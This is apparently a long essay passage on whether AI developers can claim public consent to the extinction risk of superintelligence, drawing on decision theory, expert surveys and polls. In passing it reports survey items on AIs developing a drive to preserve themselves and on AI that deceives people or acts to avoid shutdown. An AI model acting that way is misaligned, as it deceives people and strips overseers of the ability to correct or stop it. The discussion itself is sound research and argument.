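Even if everyone accepted the gamble, their agreement might mean less than it seems to if it depended on conflicting beliefs about the odds. The economists Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel because each is confident that he will win. They can't both be right, and if they agreed on the odds, at least one might prefer to call it off. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity".

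A race to build superintelligence could work the same way. Suppose an American official and a Chinese official each think their own country has an 80% chance of getting there first. Each counts winning as +1, losing as −1 and having no race as 0. Each expects to gain 0.6, so both favour racing. But the two chances can't add up to 160%. If the officials agreed that each country had an even chance, neither would expect to gain anything, and even the slightest risk of extinction would make racing worse for both than not racing.

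Gilboa and his colleagues concluded that unanimous agreement should settle a question only where people also agree about the probabilities. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a group that follows this weaker rule should take a weighted average of its members' probabilities and, separately, a weighted sum of the values they place on the outcomes. Counting votes for or against the gamble mixes members' probabilities with their values.

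People can also agree to the gamble while having different risks in mind. A healthy programmer thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1% and would accept up to 5%. A retired nurse with cancer thinks it is 40% and would accept up to 60%. Both vote yes. If the real risk is 1%, both would still agree after learning it, so their unanimity isn't spurious in the way the duellists' is. But if it is 20%, the programmer has voted for something she would refuse if she knew the odds. A developer who relied on her vote would have her agreement to the project but not to its actual risk. To learn more, he would have to ask people both how likely they think a catastrophe is and the highest risk they would accept.

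### Does choosing for billions justify less caution?

A choice that looks reasonably cautious for one person can look wasteful to a designer or regulator who considers thousands of such choices together. Someone who chooses for many people might therefore seem to have a reason to ignore their caution. The philosopher Johanna Thoma has examined this kind of conflict in her work on artificial agents that take risks on people's behalf.

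Suppose a doctor can give each patient either a safe treatment worth 8 or a risky one with an 85% chance of being worth 10 and a 15% chance of being worth nothing. A cautious patient might sensibly choose the safe treatment, although the risky one is worth 8.5 on average. But if a health service gives the risky treatment to a thousand patients whose outcomes are independent, their average benefit will almost certainly exceed 8. The service faces hardly any risk overall, so its director has some reason to ignore each patient's caution, though about 150 patients will get nothing and may object.

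This reasoning doesn't work for a risk of extinction, because everyone's outcome depends on the same event. If the treatment either worked for all thousand patients or failed for all of them, treating more people wouldn't make the average more predictable. There would still be a 15% chance that everyone got nothing. A developer who gambles with eight billion lives can't expect good luck for some people to make up for bad luck for others. The gamble is as uncertain for humanity as it is for each person, so the number of people involved gives the developer no reason to be less cautious than they are.

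## Who decides what fully informed people would agree to?

When a developer claims that fully informed people would accept the AI gamble, those people are hypothetical, so someone has to decide what they know, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and what they care about. For example, if an imagined programmer would accept a risk of up to 5%, whoever imagines her can make her agree or refuse by choosing how likely she thinks a catastrophe is.

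A person who was literally fully informed would know whether the superintelligence was going to kill her, so she wouldn't be gambling. She would agree if the project was going to succeed and refuse if it wasn't. If the chance of catastrophe is 40%, there is a 60% chance that fully informed people would agree, and a developer could truthfully say that they would probably accept. But he could say the same of any gamble that is more likely than not to succeed. Her answer can show whether she would accept a risk only if she doesn't know everything, and someone has to decide how much she knows.

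### Railton's adviser

Philosophers have developed the idea of a fully informed self mainly to explain what is good for a person. People want some things by mistake, which is a problem for the simplest view, that whatever a person wants is good for her. In an example from crazy88 and a co-author on the forum LessWrong, someone wants to drink from a glass that he thinks contains water but that actually contains bleach. Many philosophers have therefore looked to what people would want if they were informed. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) traces the inspiration for this approach to John Stuart Mill and lists Rawls and Harsanyi among its supporters.

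The philosopher Peter Railton gave the best-known version in 1986. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) quotes Railton's definition of a person's good as "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his situation while "fully and vividly informed" and free of errors in reasoning. The informed self advises the actual self because the two have different needs. For example, a man who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but his informed self already knows and has no desire to look it up.

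Even if Railton is right, a developer could at most use his theory to learn what an informed person would want, and knowing that would not give the developer permission to impose it.

Sobel criticised Railton's kind of theory in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, fifteen years before he defended the use of informed desires. According to Shemmer, he and the philosopher Connie Rosati both argue that nobody could be fully informed in the way the theory requires. To compare two lives, the adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside, and one viewpoint can exclude the other. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, explains this with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Anyone can taste liquorice ice cream and then peach, but a person who fully appreciates the sympathetic life has sensibilities that the obtuse life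 would stifle. An adviser who could appreciate both would have no settled personality on which to base a preference.

Sobel considers an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and gets all her memories back at the end. He objects that suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it, and that the process might drive her insane. He also worries that an adviser who had experienced near-perfect lives might decide that her actual self would be better off dead, just as we might think we would be better off dead after severe brain damage.

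This last worry applies to AI. An adviser who had lived for 1,400 years in perfect health and great wealth might think that a retired bus driver with a bad back and a garden he enjoys has so little to lose that he should take the gamble even at a 90% risk. An adviser who had watched her children die in an AI catastrophe might tell him to refuse even at 1%. Both have experience that he lacks, so whoever chooses which experiences the adviser should have largely determines the advice.

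Rosati also argues that a person might not care what her informed self wants, since she may think this self is "not really her". Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate, who needn't order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to. Shemmer gives the example of an informed self who converts to a religion when the evidence permits this but doesn't require it. Similarly, someone who had read everything about AI might come to believe that humanity should make way for a superior successor. The evidence doesn't require that belief, and making way for a successor would be strange advice for a woman who wants her grandchildren to live.

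Shemmer proposes that advice should count only if the adviser could in principle justify it to the actual person, or at least to someone that person has good reason to trust. Otherwise it is an imposition. A developer who accepted this condition would have some reason to explain his case to real people and see whether it convinced them.

These objections are weaker against a more modest theory. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments work against an adviser who knows everything, but that she might accept one who knows only as much as the person being advised could know. For AI, we could then ask what the bus driver would want after spending a few months hearing the evidence. That question at least has an answer, and we could get some idea of it by giving real bus drivers the evidence, though they would need experts to tell them the odds.

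### What would the experts tell him?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or professional experience in machine learning. Their beliefs formed two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, and that fears of catastrophe were overstated. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

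The experts' answers varied with their jobs. When rating the claim that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), AI safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics averaged 2.93. Overall, 43% of the experts agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

Many of these experts didn't know the main arguments. For instance, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the theory that AIs with almost any final goal would try to preserve themselves. (In the abstract, Field reports that only 21% had heard of it, which is hard to reconcile with this figure.) The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

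Learning the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry may also be more likely to read the arguments. The survey isn't enough to settle this. About 90% of the people Field emailed didn't take part, and there were at most about ten safety researchers, mainly from one fellowship programme. They also knew slightly less than the others about some standard machine learning methods. Neither cluster is an obvious model for a fully informed person.

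A much larger survey found less concern. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers that 4,260 researchers gave in mid-2024. About 87% thought that the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks. Asked what one thing worried them most, only 3% named an existential risk, while more than 10% named malicious use. The 5% median comes from a 2023 survey that Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues criticise that survey for asking researchers to put a probability on extinction as if they had privileged access to the answer.

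Expertise in building AI doesn't make anyone good at forecasting extinction. But a researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone may still worry most about disinformation, because it is happening now. And someone deciding whether to accept a gamble needs at least a rough idea of the odds, even if nobody estimates them well.

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, would cause a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. But a million deaths or $100 billion in losses would count as a catastrophe, and a single bad hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses. Telling the bus driver that experts saw a 21.5% chance of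 extinction would misinform him. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses a much higher threshold, the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population, or over 800 million people, but even that is far short of extinction.

### Whose number?

The table shows how three people's predicted answers change with the source of the probability. The sources report figures from different groups, who were asked about somewhat different outcomes, so the figures don't measure the same thing, though people quote them as if they did.

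| Source of the probability | Risk | Person who accepts up to 4% | Person who accepts up to 10% | Person who accepts up to 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournament cited by Saeri and colleagues | 3% | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |
| AI researchers in 2023, median | 5% | Refuses | Agrees | Agrees |
| AI researchers in 2023, mean | 16.2% | Refuses | Refuses | Agrees |
| Audience at a Harvard event, mean | 50.5% | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

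The last figure comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which describes a self-selected audience that gave its estimates before the event began.

A developer could quote the median answer from AI researchers, a critic could quote the mean answer to the same survey question, and both could claim to have consulted the experts. If each researcher is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct figure, because it gives due weight to the minority who think disaster is likely. The median is less distorted by absurd answers. The choice between them determines whether the person who accepts a risk of up to 10% has hypothetically consented.

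### Häggström's charge of paternalism

Even if everyone agreed on the odds, people might not want what Bostrom's calculations recommend. Häggström imagines a determined defender of the calculations replying that people are deeply confused about their true preferences, which are closer to the model than to what people say they want. The defender concludes that a developer can launch early without disrespecting them.

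Häggström calls this a kind of paternalism. He doesn't object to all paternalism, but he does object to pursuing radical life extension on people's behalf when there is a 95% chance that AI kills everyone. In some of Bostrom's cases, launching immediately is still the best option at that level of risk. This would also be an unusual form of paternalism, because it would endanger people for their own good and might make the developer very rich.

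Häggström thinks Bostrom's silence about consent suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset". This seems too harsh. A medical paper can compare surgery with drugs without discussing consent forms, and Bostrom openly limits his analysis to the interests of people who already exist. Häggström expects this defence and calls the limit a "deniability clause". He thinks Bostrom must take responsibility for publishing this analysis first and leaving future generations for later.

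He worries most about how powerful readers will use the paper. He fears it will encourage Amodei, who he thinks is motivated more by glory and ambition than by money and might launch a superintelligence without asking the rest of us. If a surgeon read the medical paper and then operated on people without their permission, the surgeon would bear most of the blame. But an author who knew that surgeons were preparing to do this should probably have mentioned consent.

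Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population rather than everyone, because requiring unanimity would amount to a ban, which even he might consider excessive. The outvoted minority would still bear the risk, but the majority would not have to pretend that the minority had tacitly agreed.

### If consent doesn't matter

Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, can reply that the argument about consent is a distraction. Nobody asked humanity's permission for agriculture or the industrial revolution, and it is hard to say what such permission would have looked like, yet most people are glad that both happened. On this view, developers should build superintelligence if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms and stop if they don't, whether or not people consent.

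This is more honest than inventing an agreement. But neither farming nor the steam engine could have killed everyone at once. Consequentialists also need someone to estimate the costs and benefits of AI, and they have their own reasons to care who does it.

Suppose the gamble is bad, and five companies assess it independently, each with a 10% chance of wrongly judging it good. If any company may launch on its own judgment, the chance that at least one launches is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If at least three must agree, the chance falls below 1%. If each company is equally likely to misjudge a good gamble as bad, this rule would block a good gamble less than 1% of the time. The benefit would be smaller in practice because real companies' errors are not independent: their staff read the same papers and share many of the same hopes. Still, even someone who sees no value in consent has a reason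 here not to let each developer decide alone.

### Who has a stake in the answer?

Some philosophers suspect that theories of informed desire are rigged, because their supporters can give the imagined person whatever information produces the answers they already believe. Enoch has developed this criticism in most detail. Sobel replies that the information is meant to show people what their options would really be like. He compares this to a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream, in which the testers might cleanse the person's palate between flavours and work under double-blind conditions so that nobody, including the test's designer, is guided by the answer they want. Sobel adds that it is very hard to know what a highly idealised person would want, so anyone hoping to rig the answer would be unlikely to choose this method.

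That is a fair defence of the philosophers, but the same difficulty is convenient for a developer, since nobody can prove his prediction wrong. He also knows which answer he wants. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards people who assess a technology in which they have political or financial stakes, and few people have larger stakes than the heads of AI companies.

These executives have sometimes acknowledged the danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Altman calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". An executive can be frank about the risk and still overestimate how many people would accept it, because he finds the potential benefits exciting and would receive an unusually large share of them. Saeri and colleagues report a related mismatch. Their experts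 considered developers and governments most responsible for dealing with AI risks, but users and the general public most vulnerable to them.

Other people have stakes too. A government may want its country to get superintelligence before a rival does. Critics of AI have reputations and sometimes salaries to protect. Someone who has spent twenty years warning of catastrophe would find it hard to conclude that most people would willingly risk one.

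A man with motor neurone disease may have more reason than anyone to hope that fully informed people would agree to the risk. A fair decision has to take his illness into account, but it needn't protect a shareholder's investment or a campaigner's reputation. He should be able to put his case to whoever decides, but neither he nor the mother of a healthy baby should be the only judge of what healthy people would accept.

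### Experts, legislators and citizens chosen by lot

Expert panels are best suited to estimating the odds. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave anonymous ratings with reasons, read each other's reasons, and could change their ratings over three rounds. This process can clear up disagreements caused by misread definitions, and it makes it harder for a prominent expert to sway the others. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it to find out what drove their disagreement, and reported the findings in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

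A panel like this can tell the public which probabilities are defensible and why experts differ, but its average estimate depends on who is invited. If safety researchers put the risk at 30% and other experts put it at 3%, a panel with one safety researcher in ten gives an average of 5.7%, and an evenly split panel gives 16.5%. No panel can work out how much risk a farmer should accept for his children, because that depends on what he values.

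Elected legislators can turn a decision into law, and they have some authority to accept a risk on behalf of their own citizens, as they did with nuclear power in 1957. But they would be poor judges of what informed citizens would want, because they mostly hear from uninformed voters and well-informed lobbyists.

Citizens chosen by lot, as many courts choose jurors, could give a better idea of what fully informed people would agree to. A hundred people might spend several months hearing from AI developers, their critics, doctors and patients, with pay and time off work so that poorer people could take part. They could then say how large they think the risk is and how much risk they would accept. Few of them would have money or a career at stake. Their answers would be evidence of how people like them respond to the facts, which developers can otherwise only imagine.

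Sceptics can object that a few months isn't long enough, and that we rightly leave vaccine policy to people with doctorates. But vaccine experts mostly agree about the evidence, and nearly everyone shares their aim of preventing disease. AI experts agree about much less, and the panel members could say how much risk they would take without resolving the technical dispute. A more serious objection is that they might answer the wrong question. If asked about AI policy, they might consider what is good for the country or defer to whichever expert sounded most sensible, and never consider what they would accept for themselves. The organisers would have to ask them both what policy they favour and what risk they would personally accept.

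Small samples also limit what a panel can show. With a hundred members, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so a panel could vote 55% in favour even if most of the population were against. A sample of a thousand would cut the margin to about three points, if the people who accepted the invitation were like those who declined. A hundred people drawn from the whole world would include about four Americans and quite possibly nobody with a terminal illness.

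The organisers would also have a lot of power, because they would choose the witnesses and write the briefing papers. They could limit this power by letting each side pick its own witnesses, or by running several panels with different briefings. If a panel briefed by developers accepted a 10% risk and one briefed by their critics refused 1%, nobody could honestly claim to know what informed people would accept. If the panels gave similar answers, a prediction based on them would deserve much more trust.

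Even then, a panel of a hundred strangers who agreed to the gamble could not consent for anyone else, since nobody outside the panel had authorised them to. A refusal would be more decisive, because if most of a well-run panel heard the developer's best case and still said no, he could hardly keep claiming that people would agree if they understood.

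## What does public opinion show about the risks people accept?

A developer who claims that people would accept the AI gamble is making a prediction that pollsters can partly test. They can easily find out whether people would agree *if asked*, by asking them. Testing whether people would agree *if informed* is harder. Researchers can compare people who know more about AI with people who know less, or give some respondents extra facts, but a survey can't make anyone fully informed. Ordinary polls reveal almost nothing about whether people would agree *if impartial*, because respondents know their own age and wealth. Researchers have used the veil of ignorance to get round this.

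A developer who relies on hypothetical consent should care about polls because they give some evidence of whether people would agree to the risk, even though approval in a poll isn't itself consent.

### Is AI moving too fast?

In late September 2026, 64% of 2,140 American adults surveyed thought AI was developing too fast, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Another 27% thought the pace was about right, according to Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives a figure very similar to the 64% for February. In a January Fox News poll, 60% of registered voters thought people were taking up AI too fast.

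| Poll | Date | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | None reported |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Fox News | January 2026 | 60% | 30% | 6% | None reported |

The 16% in Pew's poll who weren't sure seem to be almost entirely people who might otherwise have said the pace was right or too slow. The polls were months apart, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some of the people who appear to approve of AI's pace have no opinion about it.

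Saying that AI is developing too fast doesn't mean rejecting the risk of extinction. People who object to the pace may still want the technology, and their main concern may be something else. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, worries most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. The 27% who find the pace about right haven't thereby accepted a chance of being killed by AI, since they may not have thought about its dangers.

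Party loyalty also affects the answers. In a YouGov (2026) poll from around the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said that AI was advancing too quickly. By September, AP-NORC found a much wider gap, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans agreeing. The two pollsters may have worded their questions differently, but President Trump had meanwhile argued against slowing down, which may have changed some Republicans' minds. Earlier in the year, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked how AI would affect the government's effectiveness over ten years. Among Republicans, 32% expected a good effect and 22% a bad one, compared with 17% and 37% among Democrats. These answers may depend as much on who is running the government as on AI.

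Both parties want the government to control AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting innovation. People who want pilots to hold licences usually still want to fly, and support for AI regulation similarly suggests that people would agree with conditions rather than refuse.

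### Should anyone build superintelligence?

A more relevant poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), came out that October with the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The firm surveyed 2,000 American adults online. Respondents read a definition of "superhuman AI" close to the usual meaning of superintelligence, and read that proponents expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. They then rated particular benefits and risks as reasons for or against building it, and said how it should be developed.

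According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% of respondents said nobody should ever develop superintelligence, and 34% said developers should do so only after confirming that they can control it and make it safe. Bryson Gillette classed 16% as "bought in", meaning they favoured development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and another 16% as ambiguous.

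These figures weaken a developer's claim that people would accept the gamble as things stand. Even if everyone in the ambiguous group accepted it, support would reach only 32%. Satisfying the people who want proof of safety first would raise it to 66%, which gives the developer a reason to do the safety work before claiming anyone's agreement.

The 34% chose an answer that is easy to like, because hardly anyone would choose to build a dangerous machine before checking that it was safe. Their answer doesn't show how safe superintelligence would have to be. Some of them might count a 1% risk of extinction as safe enough, and others might not accept one in a million. The 30% who said "never" are easier to interpret, because they refused even a safe superintelligence. They may have had reasons besides extinction, such as not wanting machines to make humanity's decisions.

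People also support policies that conflict with each other. In the same poll, 52% of respondents who worked in AI supported unrestricted development, but even more or as many supported heavily regulated development, which was the group's most supported approach. Some of them must therefore have endorsed both. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) emphasizes that 73% of all respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development. That figure would be stronger evidence of what people prefer if respondents had been able to choose only one approach.

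The institute paid for a poll on a cause it campaigns for, so the results are worth comparing with other surveys. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in the same month and found "mixed views" about AI, with people seeing both risks and benefits. Bryson Gillette's respondents also saw both. 58% thought ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to build superhuman AI, and 66% thought the possible extinction of humanity was a good reason not to.

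An amateur poll found even more hostility. *My hobby running deranged surveys*, a LessWrong post, describes paying an online polling service to put unusual questions to Americans, a few hundred at a time. Only 6% thought that building superintelligent AI was a good idea, and 75% thought it was a bad one, while 12% called AI that improves itself a good idea. Self-improving AI is one of the likelier routes to superintelligence, so the difference suggests that many people react to the sound of the words. Even so, large majorities opposed both, so the Future of Life Institute's sponsorship can't fully explain the hostile results.

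### What risk would people take for a longer life?

None of these polls measured how large a risk people would accept, or in exchange for what. In an exchange on Häggström's Substack, one participant couldn't see why most people would reject even a 1% risk of extinction for such a large potential gain. Another replied that people should at least be asked for permission "before we set the world on fire". The obvious next step was to study what risks people would accept.

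*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians, half of whom would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

Bostrom's simplest model implies that this offer is well worth accepting, since someone with 40 years left to live should accept a risk of up to 33% in exchange for another 20 years. Half of the respondents rejected one-thirtieth of that risk, even though the offer also included a stable climate. Either many people don't value their lives in the way the model assumes, or they didn't believe the offer.

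If the answers are sincere, the median Australian would accept a risk of up to about 1% for these benefits. In a vote, a majority would then reject any project with a higher risk, such as the 5% that the median AI researcher estimated. The benefits in the question were more modest than the 1,400 years that Bostrom imagines, so some of those who refused might accept a larger risk for a larger benefit. But the half who didn't refuse a 1% risk haven't said they would accept 5%. To find out how many people accept each level of risk, researchers would have to offer the same people several probabilities or ask them to name their limit.

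Noetel reports that 80% of respondents would also support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Under Bostrom's method, launching at once is better if success would bring very long lives. About 2.5% of people die each year in his model, so only about 78% of those now alive would live through the delay. Launching at once would leave 95% of people alive to benefit, while waiting would leave about 77% after the remaining 0.5% risk.

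A majority supported even a delay of 50 years. Most people now over 40 would be dead by then, so they would be giving up the benefits of advanced AI for other people's safety. This supports Häggström's complaint that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom ordinary people seem to care about. It is weaker evidence if respondents didn't think about what they would lose by waiting. Noetel's question mentions the reduction in risk but no harm from delay. A fairer question would also mention harms such as deaths from diseases that AI might have cured.

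Noetel's headline finding is harder to use. In the survey, 94% of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the chance of dying is about 1 in 30 million per flight. But people naturally ask for a lot of safety when they don't have to give anything up for it. Most of the same people supported the ten-year delay, which would still leave a 0.5% risk, 150,000 times the risk of a flight. These answers aren't necessarily inconsistent, because people can prefer a 0.5% risk to a 5% one without finding 0.5% acceptable. But we can't tell from either answer how much risk they would accept.

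### Did people believe the offer?

The best defence of the developer is that people don't take wonderful offers seriously, and the LessWrong polls provide some evidence for this. Only 51% of respondents thought the world would be better if everyone could work on whatever they wanted, as much as they wanted, and still live well while robots did the rest. The writer suspected that the robots had put people off, but when another version replaced them with magic, support fell to 38%, with 34% opposed. Even the idea of everyone earning ten times as much after inflation had only 39% support.

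Most people probably do want to be ten times richer. One reader compared the question to a cold call offering half-price car insurance, which everybody would like but few believe. Another suggested that people suspect a catch, as they might with a genie. Some respondents may also have thought that if everyone earned ten times as much, nobody would be better off. If Australians treated the offer to "solve climate change and live 20 years longer" the same way, their refusal partly reflects how much they trust whoever is offering. Only 23% of them trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

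But when the LessWrong writer asked people whether they would choose to "live forever in perfect health and youth", with the option of changing their minds, 66% said yes and 14% said no. This counts against the common belief, which Häggström seems to share, that ordinary people have little interest in very long lives. Developers who promise long life are promising something popular, so the hostility to superintelligence must come largely from how they propose to achieve it, or from disbelief that they can.

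### Who is most opposed?

Bostrom thinks the old and the poor have more reason to hurry AI development than the young and comfortable, but in most polls the old and the poor are more cautious. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 45% of respondents who did not support building superhuman AI were 55 or older, while 39% of those who did were under 35. YouGov found that 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace of AI was about right, compared with 18% of older adults. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) also found older Australians more sceptical.

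The results by income show the same pattern. An immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe was the second most popular policy among Bryson Gillette's respondents with household incomes under $50,000. It wasn't in the top three among those with incomes of $100,000 or more, whose most popular choice was regulating AI like software.

Bostrom may still be right about what would be good for these people. An old man may say that AI is moving too fast because a scammer called him imitating his grandson's voice, and perhaps nobody has suggested to him that AI could make him young again. But a developer can't claim that the old and the poor are eager for the gamble just because they have the most to gain from it.

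Age differences also depend on the question. In a December 2025 poll, Fox News asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. About 8 in 10 chose the careful approach. This time, people under 30 were more likely to favour care, and those over 65 were more likely to favour speed. Older voters may have been responding more to the mention of China than to anything about AI.

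Women are more cautious than men. About two-thirds of the people who were bought in to superhuman AI were men, which implies roughly 21% of all men and 11% of all women. People who are more willing to take risks in general also tend to support AI more. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes a survey that asked people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and to say how far they agreed that they supported further development of AI. Each extra point of willingness was associated with about 0.2 more points of support. A developer who finds the gamble attractive may therefore be unusually willing to take risks, and be guessing what more cautious people would say. Buchak's advice to assume the most cautious reasonable attitude when choosing for strangers would correct for this.

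All these respondents live in the United States or Australia, which together have less than 5% of the world's people. Their answers refute the claim that everybody would agree, but not the claim that most of humanity would. Indians, Chinese and Nigerians far outnumber Americans and Australians. People with shorter or poorer lives might see the gamble differently, or they might be as cautious as poorer Americans are.

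### Do people who know more object less?

People who know more about AI appear to be more wary of superhuman AI, so a developer can't easily dismiss these results by saying that people are hostile because they don't understand AI. Bryson Gillette asked respondents which of various things AI can already do, and grouped the respondents by how many of 16 answers they got right. Of those with high scores, 72% were not bought in to superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those with low scores. High scorers were also more likely to see human extinction as a good reason not to build it (79% to 48%).

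The link between knowledge and opposition is weaker evidence that informed people would refuse than it looks. The pollster gave respondents credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and can act to avoid being shut down. Someone who already thinks AI is dangerous will tend to get both right, so part of the link comes from how the pollster defined knowledge.

Other measures of knowledge give the opposite result. Among people who said they had advanced or expert knowledge of AI, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 39% of daily users. These respondents may understand the technology better, overrate their knowledge, or earn their living from it. Developers will define the informed public as people who work in AI, and their critics will define it as people who know that AI can lie, so each side will find support for its own position.

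Giving information to people chosen at random avoids this problem. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* cites two versions of a question from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute. In the shorter version, 72% of Americans wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. With more detail, 72% still wanted to slow it down, but 15% wanted to speed it up. The detail seems to have persuaded people with no firm opinion without changing opponents' minds. However, a paragraph of detail is far from full information, and more detail might have changed more answers.

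*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares a Harvard audience's estimates of the risk before and after a talk, which gives people more to think about than a paragraph does. The median audience member already put the risk at between 40 and 60% on arrival, so the audience was not representative of the general public, regardless of the talk's effect. The researchers also point out that their question differed from the one AI researchers had answered, because it added the condition that AI development went ahead "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of asking for a number. People might reasonably give a higher figure if they have to assume that nobody intervenes.

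A citizens' panel would be a much better test, especially if its members wrote down the highest risk they would accept before and after hearing the evidence. If they lowered their estimate of the risk from 20% to 2% but still refused anything above 1%, they would vote against the developer despite accepting its technical argument.

### Worried users

Americans are using AI more, but their opinion of it has not improved. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that roughly one in four adults used chatbots daily, and that more people expected AI to harm them than help them. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the same spring, also reported rising use and increasingly negative views.

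Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022, soon after ChatGPT came out, to 52% in summer 2023, and it was still 52% in June 2026. The share who were more excited fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026. Three years of living with chatbots did not reduce the concern, although Starr's method assumes that people gradually come to accept a technology they live with.

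In an older YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Using AI may not be what causes the concern, since younger people may both use it more and worry about it more. But because most of these users say the risk worries them, it would be a mistake to count them all as having accepted it.

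Chatbot use is poor evidence that people accept the risk of an AI catastrophe, because giving up chatbots doesn't make anyone safer from one. A developer could argue that what people do is a better guide to what they accept than the worries they report. That is fair when people say they worry about sugar and then eat cake, because they could avoid the sugar by skipping the cake.

Most people rarely think about extinction. According to *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, an earlier survey found that Australians were most concerned about AI harming people through misuse or accident, about cyberattacks and about job losses. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talking to people directly about existential risk won't build the movement needed to get AI regulated. When pollsters ask about extinction, respondents may give opinions they formed on the spot and will soon forget.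 A developer is entitled to discount such answers somewhat but can't treat them as acceptance, because people can refuse a risk they had never thought about before being asked.

Support for a technology is weaker evidence of consent to its risks when the supporters think those risks are low. In Roy Morgan's survey of 3,543 Australians, only 25% thought that AI posed a risk of human extinction within 20 years. If many of the others support AI, they haven't agreed to that risk, because they don't think it exists. Similarly, a programmer who votes yes to a technology because she puts the danger at 1% hasn't agreed to a greater danger.

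Campaigners can also misuse polls. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) claims that most Australians say the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, but the figure it gives is 46%, which is less than half.

### When can a developer dismiss a hostile poll?

He can reasonably dismiss a poll that asked a bad question. If the Australians were told about a 1% risk but not that people would die during a delay, he can say they would have answered differently if they had been told. He could test this prediction by giving half of a new sample the missing fact and seeing whether support for waiting falls from 80%.

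A LessWrong writer found that people who didn't want to live forever often mentioned overpopulation and inequality, so the writer asked a version of the question in which both problems were already solved. The answers hardly changed. The reasons people give aren't always their actual reasons, so a developer who answers every stated objection may still not get their consent.

If his prediction fails, he may say that people needed more time. That could be true too, and a panel that met for three months would test it. If the panel also refuses, he may say that its members were still swayed by a fear of death, or that they didn't know their true preferences. At that point he is no longer making a prediction, because no answer that real people could give would count against him. Their hypothetical consent is only his own opinion of the gamble, attributed to them.

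To avoid this, he should say beforehand what result would change his mind. For example, he might say that if fewer than half of a randomly chosen panel accept a 2% risk after hearing his best case, he will stop claiming that people would agree. His critics should do the same. Someone who cites the 64% who oppose superintelligence as proof that the public refuses, but would blame industry propaganda if 64% were in favour, isn't relying on public opinion either.
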